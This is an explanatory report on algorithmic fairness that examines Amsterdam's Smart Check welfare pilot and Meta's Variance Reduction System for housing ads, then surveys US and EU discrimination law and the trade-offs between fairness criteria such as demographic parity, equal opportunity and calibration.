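The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council called for the project to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

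### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used Smart Check to screen nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model only flagged applications. An enforcement employee then checked whether each flagged application merited investigation, and other staff investigated and made the final decision.

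The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

The city stopped the project in November 2023. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with such a large bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model.

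### Why did the bias reverse?

The auditors could not determine the cause, but the increase in investigations is easier to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, because the data came from people caseworkers had already found suspicious. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all welfare applicants. A model trained on such data tends to overestimate the risk of ordinary applicants, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

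Neither the low threshold nor the difference in base rates explains by itself why the errors moved from one group to the other. If the corrected model had equal false positive shares of 13.7% in data like those in the table, its false positive rates would be 26% for Dutch and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates held among new applicants, of whom only 7% in each group merited investigation, the model would wrongly flag 24% of Dutch and 32% of non-Dutch applicants. The bias would then fall on non-Dutch applicants, not on Dutch applicants as it did in the pilot.

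The reweighting may have overcorrected. It made the model less likely to flag applicants with characteristics common among non-Western applicants in the old data, and the link between those characteristics and real errors may have been weaker among new applicants. This could explain the reversal by nationality, but it explains the reversal by gender less well, because the city did not reweight by gender and the corrected model was still harsher on men in testing. Something else probably changed as well, such as the mix of applicants.

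The people judging the flags may also have affected the result. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If enforcement staff cleared women more readily than the experts in the earlier test, more women would count as wrongly flagged, even if the model had not changed. That would fit the city's finding that its caseworkers also wrongly flagged women more often, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

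Chance could account for some of the gender gap. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 men (15%) and 146 women (about 18%), which is 22% more. If men and women had the same risk of being wrongly flagged, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

The available records are unlikely to settle the question. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing data on individuals, so Lighthouse Reports had only totals for each group. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the corrected model differed from those it had published.

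The pilot is therefore poor evidence against equal false positive share as a criterion. The city never showed that a model chosen by another criterion would have done better on the same applicants. The mistake was assuming that a balance achieved on old cases would hold for new ones.

The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, and a welfare policy adviser told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers have resumed the screening, although the city's test had found that their errors were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

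### What Meta agreed to equalise

Meta's case concerns who sees advertisements for housing. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Meta's software decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time there is space for an ad, the software holds an auction and gives each competing ad a score:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the person will respond + ad quality

If the software predicts that men are more likely than women to click on an ad, it will show the ad mostly to men, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

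Meta first tried to solve a related problem by removing information. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, it replaced a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's customers with one that did not use age, gender or ZIP code. An outside audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the new tool still chose demographically biased audiences.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its housing ads discriminated by race, sex, religion, disability and other characteristics. The two sides settled at once. According to the department's online summary of the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also stopped using the replacement tool for housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which it launched in January 2023.

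VRS compares two sets of percentages. One is each group's share of all the ads that Meta showed to the housing ad's eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The other is each group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself, where an impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The settlement calls the distance between them "variance", although it is not the variance used in statistics:

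Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If women account for 55% of the eligible impressions but 65% of the housing ad's impressions, the variance is 10%. Ten of every hundred impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

Zero variance resembles demographic parity, except that it counts impressions rather than people. It also gives more impressions to groups that use Meta's services more.

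According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the system first lets the ad run normally for a small batch of impressions and measures the variance. In later auctions it can multiply the ad's bid to make the ad more likely to win, or leave the bid alone. After each batch it measures the variance again and adjusts its strategy. The system learned its strategies by trial and error in simulated auctions.

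VRS does not receive the sex or race of the person who might see the ad. It uses a summary of their past behaviour, which Meta acknowledges is likely to be somewhat correlated with both. To measure the results, Meta uses self-reported gender and estimates the racial mix of an audience from surnames and ZIP codes.

### The official results

The targets require Meta to achieve low variance for a minimum share of housing ads. The settlement calls this share "coverage". Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks it every four months. The June edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers January to April 2024, and the October edition covers May to August. The next table shows coverage for housing ads with at least 300 impressions.

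| Measure | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta also met all four higher targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Three of the four figures in the table improved between the two periods, but at the end of August more than a third of the ads still had a variance by estimated race above 5%.

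Guidehouse's checks are good evidence that Meta calculated its figures correctly. Guidehouse recalculated every figure and got the same results. It also found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the January to April calculation, but confirmed that including them would not have changed the outcome.

The checks are weaker evidence about the ads themselves. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse. Meta also supplies the data as totals for each ad, so Guidehouse cannot independently confirm who saw which ad. The tables compare coverage with the targets but do not show what coverage would have been without VRS. Guidehouse also receives no information about costs.

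### An audit from outside

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of VRS by buying ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads, so the researchers instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

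The audiences came from North Carolina voter records. Each had 30,000 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Testing each of six ads on three audiences, for both race and gender, gave 36 pairs.

VRS greatly reduced the variance by race. It brought the variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

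These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible shares, because Imana and colleagues could not see the ones Meta uses. They used the average delivery of their own VRS ads as the baseline, which tends to make VRS ads look close to the target. This cannot explain the whole effect, because VRS also changed who saw the ads. Black people received 60–65% of the impressions of the hair-product ad when it was undeclared, but only 43–44% when it was declared as housing.

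VRS also made the ads less efficient. On the same budget, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the ad, an outcome known as leveling down.

VRS may not be the only reason for this cost. Meta also removes certain information, such as the gender people report, from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads. Declaring an ad as housing therefore makes both changes, and the second could raise costs by making predictions of who will respond less accurate.

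The change in who saw the ads is harder to explain this way. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, and it removes the same kinds of information from them. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions still went to Black people, not far below the level with no declaration. The much larger change for housing ads is therefore probably due to VRS itself. This result, which comes from a single ad, also suggests that the voluntary version of VRS is weaker than the one the settlement requires.

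### What the target allows

A company could meet the settlement's targets without giving more people access to housing ads. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. Its variance by gender is zero, although it has reached 100 times as many men as women.

The targets also count ads of all sizes equally. They allow 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed the 10% limit on variance by race. To estimate how many impressions that could exclude, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, assuming housing ads vary similarly in size. The largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. A company could therefore meet the target by correcting only the other ads, leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta did this, but they recommend separate targets for ads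 of different sizes and counting people instead of impressions.

The targets also cover less than the lawsuit did. VRS does nothing about discrimination by disability or national origin, or against people who belong to a particular combination of groups (Ebadolahi, 2025, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*).

### A simpler alternative

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared these with a single $20 campaign that used VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group and therefore cost less per person.

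Giving each group its own budget lets the software look for the cheapest people to reach within that group and prevents it from spending one group's money on another. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. Meta would also have to divide the budgets itself, because few advertisers know the race of their audience and Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by gender. Dividing them among many overlapping groups would be difficult. If the divided campaigns were not declared as housing ads, their delivery models may have had more information to work with, which would explain part of their advantage.

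### Meta's account

Meta promised that its Variance Reduction System (VRS) would bring a "substantial, albeit imperfect" reduction in variance, but warned that it would work less well for small ads. If the system measures variance after every 15 impressions, it has 1,000 chances to adjust an ad with 15,000 impressions, but only ten for an ad with 150. Meta also adds random noise to protect people's privacy, which makes the measurements less exact. In addition, a change that improves the balance by race may worsen the balance by gender.

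Meta says changing the multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on the other ads in the auction. This is compatible with an average increase of 12%, since the price could rise in some auctions and not in others. The audit's ads were small, so the increase for a large campaign could be quite different.

Meta also questions how far its target should go, because the target ignores whether groups differ in their interest in an ad, and showing people an ad they do not want may displace one they do. This objection is stronger for job ads than for housing ads, since everyone needs housing. But Meta acknowledges that a lack of interest in a job may itself result from past exclusion.

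In July 2023, Meta welcomed the reviewer's first confirmation that VRS had met its targets in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. According to the Justice Department, court oversight and regular reviews under the settlement were to continue until June 27, 2026. Once a target expires, a company has little reason to keep the correction, especially if advertisers notice the higher cost.

### How far do the two cases generalise?

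One likely reason Meta's target held in use and Amsterdam's did not is that Meta's VRS measures each ad as it runs and adjusts within hours, while Amsterdam fixed its weights before the pilot. Meta's target is also much easier to monitor, because counting impressions by group requires no judgment about who ought to have seen the ad. Amsterdam could learn that a flag was wrong only after an employee had examined the application.

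But the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. Meta has many thousands of ads to learn from, while Amsterdam had fewer than 1,600 applications. Neither organisation tested a rival criterion on the same people, so the results don't show which criterion works better. Two cases that happen to be well documented also can't show how often a fairness target fails.

Neither Amsterdam nor Meta measured the outcome that matters most to the people affected. Amsterdam counted wrongful flags but not the delayed payments or distress that followed. Meta and its auditors tracked who saw an ad, without tracking who found a home.

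## Which criteria does the law require or forbid?

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union rarely requires a specific fairness criterion, but it limits how an organisation may satisfy one. Setting a separate threshold for each group usually loses the least accuracy, but it is the method most likely to be illegal.

### Two kinds of discrimination

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, as when a bank sets a higher credit threshold for women. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. The EU's terms for roughly the same two ideas are direct and indirect discrimination.

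The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, which excluded Black workers disproportionately and had no significant relation to job performance. The Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Under amendments that Congress passed in 1991, a case has three steps:

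1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a lawsuit.

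### Where the law names a measure

The best-known legal measure is the four-fifths guideline, part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* discussed how existing Title VII requirements apply to selection tools that use AI.

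The following table applies the guideline to four imaginary hiring tools. The first uses the selection rates of the lender from the earlier sections, and the second uses those of a perfect classifier for the same applicants.

| Tool | Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Ratio | Below four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's classifier | 56% | 38% | 68% | Yes |
| A perfect classifier | 60% | 30% | 50% | Yes |
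| A tool that selects very few people | 2% | 1.5% | 75% | Yes |
| A tool that selects nearly everyone | 95% | 80% | 84% | No |

The guideline is therefore a loose form of demographic parity. The lender's classifier satisfies equalized odds but fails the guideline, because it selects 38 people from B and would have to select at least 45 to reach four-fifths of A's rate. The last tool passes the guideline even though it rejects one group four times as often as the other.

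An employer whose ratio is below 80% can still comply with the law by showing that the tool is job-related. Small numbers also make the ratio unreliable. If an employer selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is 67%, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 83%. The agencies may also find adverse impact when the ratio is above 80%, if the gap is statistically significant and matters in practice. For example, if an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 90%, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

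New York City requires employers to publish a similar ratio under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 5, 2023. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by the rate of the most selected category. If the tool only scores people, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median.

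Auditors must calculate selection-rate ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 white women and 20 of 100 white men. The ratios by sex and by race are both 100%, but Black women are selected at only 50% of the rate for Black men or white women.

The city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require auditors to compare error rates. An employer can publish a ratio of 50% and still comply, although other discrimination laws also apply. Settlements can also set a measure for one company, as Meta's did for housing ads.

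### Separate thresholds by group

The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid American employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the standard way of achieving equal opportunity after training, even when the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. It also rules out group-specific lotteries for equalized odds.

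The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits disparate treatment in lending. For decades, lenders could still run special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise be refused credit, and could reserve some of these programmes for a particular race or sex. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule (*12 CFR Part 1002*) that bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who is eligible for these programmes.

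These bans have a cost, because a classifier that cannot use group membership may satisfy a constraint by selecting fewer people from both groups.

### Constraints applied only in training

Engineers can use group labels to train a model and then deploy it without them. Everyone then faces the same rule and threshold, so the ban on separate cut-offs does not clearly apply. But the provision also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of a test because of race or sex, and it does not address machine learning.

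In *Ricci*, the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This gives some support to employers who consider racial fairness when training a model, because training a model is more like designing a test than discarding its results after people have taken it.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, takes a stricter view. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, a penalty for unequal selection rates would be hard to defend because its explicit purpose is to alter that balance. An employer might more easily defend collecting better data on a group whose applicants the model often misclassifies,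 because the aim is to assess them correctly.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Suppose an employer trains two equally accurate models. Given 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, the first model selects 56 from A and 38 from B, and the second selects 52 from A and 42 from B. The second model raises the ratio of B's selection rate to A's from 68% to 81% without using anyone's group to make decisions. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

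This method has the clearest legal support of the three. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should use the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid", and should look for such alternatives when they validate a test. An employer that refuses such an alternative can also be held liable at the third step of a Title VII case.

The guidelines and the Office of Legal Counsel disagree about what counts as an equally good alternative. Under the guidelines, a model that is one percentage point less accurate might be "substantially equally valid". The Office of Legal Counsel would require the worker to prove that the alternative serves the employer's purpose just as well, with cost taken into account, and would side with the employer if the point is reasonably debatable. Its view of racial motives could also make searching for an alternative risky. An employer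 takes less legal risk if it compares models before deployment and records their accuracy and selection rates. Switching models after people have received their results would look more like what New Haven did.

### Federal policy on employment in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order changes what the agencies enforce but cannot amend a statute. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, the EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democratic appointee, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may contain biases.

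In its June 9, 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. In its view, Title VII should cover only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion relies partly on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that adopted a similar limit for part of the Voting Rights Act.

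*Griggs* is an obstacle to this argument because the Court held Duke Power liable despite findings that the company had no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race. But Congress wrote the three-step test into the statute twenty years later without requiring proof of likely intent. Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable. The firm expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court.

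The EEOC then began withdrawing its own guidance. On June 29, 2026, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective July 6. Employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026).

The EEOC may rescind the four-fifths guideline next. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to rescind its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal later went to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the EEOC goes ahead, workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Employers would lose the EEOC's framework for proving that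 a test is job-related, although courts might continue to apply its principles.

### Federal policy on lending in 2025 and 2026

Lending rules have changed more. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact but never set a numerical ratio. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test and states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* gives the effective date as July 21, 2026.

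The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. The earlier rule rested on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, which said that *Griggs* should guide how courts and agencies applied the Act. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations challenged the new rule in federal court on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule. The Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

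Mortgages are different, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency cannot overrule that decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the new rule will matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance. State law may still apply to these products. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules for lenders.

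A national lender may have to justify a score's disparate impact when it uses the score for mortgages, but not when it uses the same score for credit cards. Setting separate thresholds by race or sex is disparate treatment in both cases.

### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU directives adopted between 2000 and 2006 prohibit discrimination by race and sex in employment and in access to goods and services. They also prohibit discrimination by religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment. A neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. If an equally effective model would disadvantage the group less, an organisation will struggle to show that its own model is necessary. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the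 organisation must prove that there was none.

The directives set no numerical limit. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that gave protection against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, so the women's rate was 89% of the men's. The Court thought this gap too small to establish indirect discrimination on its face, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for long.

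EU law also limits separate thresholds. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified rivals. Lowering a hiring threshold for women would raise the same problem. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, effective December 21, 2012. It did so even though prices that ignore sex may be less well calibrated for each sex. The directives do not address constraints applied only in training.

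### What the AI Act asks about bias

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies most systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. Providers must document the metrics they use to test for potentially discriminatory impacts, but the Act does not name a metric or set a permitted gap between groups.

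Article 10 also lets providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This permission makes it easier to check whether a system meets a fairness criterion, but it does not exempt anyone from the ban on direct discrimination.

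The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to hiring, credit and benefits systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest. A provider should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

### Do criteria based on past outcomes preserve inequality?

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that many popular criteria fit poorly with EU law because they are bias-preserving, meaning that a model that copied the recorded outcomes perfectly would satisfy them. Suppose an employer used to hire 60 of every 100 applicants from group A and 30 of every 100 from group B. A model that reproduces those decisions makes no errors according to the records, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds, equal error rate and predictive parity.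 It fails demographic parity, which the paper calls bias-transforming, because it hires the two groups at different rates.

"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" argues that EU law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination. An organisation that chooses a bias-preserving criterion should therefore have to justify treating the past as an acceptable baseline.

"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" recommends measuring conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people selected, among applicants who are alike in some legitimate respect. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply for a job that accepts half its applicants, and 20 men and 80 women apply for one that accepts a tenth. If men and women succeed equally often within each job, women make up 59% of all those refused but only 30% of those selected,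 even though the disparity within each job is zero. Whether to compare applicants overall or within each job depends on whether the choice of job is a legitimate explanation or itself a product of discrimination, and a formula can't settle that question.

The argument is strongest when the records are past decisions, as in hiring. It is weaker for loan repayment, because a default is a real event rather than a lender's decision, even if unequal wealth helped cause it. EU law also allows an organisation to justify unequal selection rates, and *Abrahamsson* limits how far an employer can go to equalise them. So the argument gives organisations a good reason to measure and explain gaps in selection rates, but it does not establish a legal duty to eliminate them.

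## Which criterion suits which decision?

The choice of criterion depends mostly on what the decision does to people and what the records measure. Unequal false positive rates matter a great deal if people who are wrongly flagged go to jail, and very little if they get a free eye test. The law leaves much of the choice open, but an organisation can usually rule out some criteria by answering several questions about the decision before it trains a model.

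### Who gains, and who pays for mistakes?

The easiest question to answer is whether selection benefits or burdens the person selected. Ghani, Rodolfa and Cheng (2023), in *Determining Fairness Goals when Designing AI Systems*, advise public agencies to compare false positive rates when an action is punitive, such as a tax audit, because it harms people who are wrongly selected. When an action is assistive, such as rental assistance, they advise comparing false negative rates, because the harm falls on people who are wrongly passed over. Equalizing false negative rates is also known as equal opportunity. Which rule applies to a score depends on how the score is used. COMPAS produces more false positives among Black defendants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that this seems unfair to them if a high score leads to jail, but not if it leads to helpful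 services.

People may disagree about which mistake is worse. Ghani and colleagues point out that in a diabetes screening programme, testing a healthy patient is roughly neutral for the patient but wastes the administrator's money. An administrator might therefore want to track false positives, while patients care about missed cases. The patients' view should count for more in choosing a fairness criterion, because wasted money gives no patient grounds to complain of unequal treatment. It is a reason to set a stricter threshold for everybody.

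As with the lender's cut-off, the best threshold also depends on how the harms of the two kinds of error compare. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) describes a mother who found a live bat in the house where her baby slept. The baby almost certainly did not have rabies, but the doctor recommended the shots because untreated rabies is fatal. If missing a case is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, a doctor should treat anyone whose risk is above 5%. The harm of an error may also differ between groups. Unnecessarily high bail, for example, is a heavier burden on a poor defendant than on a rich one. The philosopher Robert Long argues that fairness then calls for a different threshold in each group, although the law often forbids this when the groups are races or sexes.

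### What do the records measure?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argued in 2016 that the choice of criterion depends on a belief about the data that the data cannot confirm. An employer that relies on past appraisal scores might believe that differences in the scores reflect real differences ("what you see is what you get"), or that the groups are equal in what matters and any difference comes from how people were measured ("we're all equal").

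Suppose 60% of group A and 30% of group B have good appraisals, and an employer interviews only those people. If the appraisals are accurate, the employer treats everyone correctly. If they understate B's work and 60% of B are in fact good, the employer wrongly turns away 30 of every 100 people in B, and demographic parity is the better criterion. The appraisal data are consistent with both beliefs. An employer can narrow the disagreement by collecting new data, for example by asking managers to re-mark a sample of work with the names removed.

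Accurate records can still reflect injustice. In 2021, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi added people's innate potential to this scheme. If two groups were born with equal potential but one went to worse schools, its members may really be less qualified, through no fault of their own. On some views of equality, demographic parity is then justified.

Past injustice supports demographic parity only when selection benefits the people selected. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) illustrate this limit in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in group A will develop a deadly disease, but only 100 of 1,000 in group B, because healthy food is scarce where A's members live. Preventive treatment has severe side effects. A perfect test would treat 200 people in A and 100 in B. Demographic parity with the same number of treatments would mean 150 in each group, so 50 people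 in A who need treatment would go without it and 50 healthy people in B would suffer side effects. Group A's lack of healthy food is unjust, but equal selection would make the injustice worse.

Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to Microsoft's fairness toolkit, suggests demographic parity when the input data are known to contain biases. This advice is too broad. The lender whose records mislabelled 10 of B's 30 repayers had biased data, but B's true base rate was still half of A's, so demographic parity overcorrected. An organisation that distrusts its records needs at least a rough idea of how wrong they are.

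### Is the number of places fixed, and does selection help people who fail?

If places are limited, a place denied to one person goes to another. Weerts and colleagues note that when an employer overlooks a good candidate from an advantaged group, someone else gets the interview. By contrast, nobody gains when a hospital misses a patient. The leveling-down objection is therefore much weaker when places are fixed, and the criterion becomes a rule for sharing them out.

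For example, a charity has 30 rent grants. In group A, 60 of 100 households face eviction, and in group B, 30 of 100 do. Suppose its predictions are good enough for every grant to reach a household in need:

| Rule | Grants to A and B | Share of households in need who get a grant, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 15, 15 | 25%, 50% |
| Equal opportunity | 20, 10 | 33%, 33% |
| Predictive parity | Any split | Anything from none to all of B's, for example |

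Equal opportunity requires the charity to share the grants in proportion to need. Predictive parity doesn't help the charity decide how to divide them, because every grant goes to a household in need under any division.

A decision-maker should also consider what happens to people who are selected and then fail. An applicant who does badly in a job interview loses little more than an afternoon. A borrower who defaults, or a student who leaves university with debts and no degree, may end up worse off than before. Demographic parity suits interviews much better than loans, because under it a selection that ends badly still counts as a success for the group.

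### Arguments for and against each criterion

The case for demographic parity is strongest when everyone has an equal claim to something and benefits from getting it. It also doesn't require outcome records.

The best-known objection to demographic parity is that a company can satisfy it while selecting carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups but takes care only in group A. Suppose it hires 20 people from each group, and 18 from A do well but only 8 from B. Group B now has a bad track record that could count against its members later. This can happen without any ill will, for instance if the company has mostly hired from A in the past and knows better what to look for there. Barocas and colleagues compare it to the "glass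 cliff", where struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives and often replace them with white men when results are poor.

This is a good reason not to use demographic parity alone. If the company also had to report the success rate of its hires in each group, a gap between 90% and 40% would be hard to miss. Different base rates might explain part of the gap, but the company would still have to look into it.

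Equal opportunity protects people who would succeed if given the chance, which is what many people mean by fairness in hiring or lending. Its main weakness is that it ignores false positives, so Fairlearn recommends it only when extra false positives are much less likely to cause harm than missed true positives.

Critics also object that equal opportunity treats the recorded outcome as a measure of merit. Barocas and colleagues reply that this is a problem for all machine learning trained on such records, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate outcome, it may be right to stop using the method. This reply is incomplete, because the organisation still has to choose people somehow, and its managers may rely on the same flawed records.

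Equalized odds draws attention to who is harmed by a classifier's mistakes. This matters because error rates are often higher for people who are already disadvantaged. The philosopher David Grant adds that someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may find it hard to prove that, because the available evidence makes them look like their neighbours.

Enforcing equalized odds usually lowers accuracy and may require deciding some cases by lottery. Weerts and colleagues object that two nearly identical people can then get different decisions, and that nothing in the method limits how many people face the lottery. In an extreme case, that could be everyone in a group.

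These objections apply to enforcing equalized odds, not to measuring it. Barocas and colleagues argue that reporting error rates by group encourages organisations to collect better data for the group with more errors. If nothing can reduce those errors, they say, it is fair to ask whether the organisation should use machine learning for the decision.

Predictive parity, and calibration in particular, helps the person who reads the score. A judge who sees "high risk" can interpret it the same way regardless of the defendant's race. If scores were miscalibrated, judges would have a reason to treat the same score differently for Black and white defendants.

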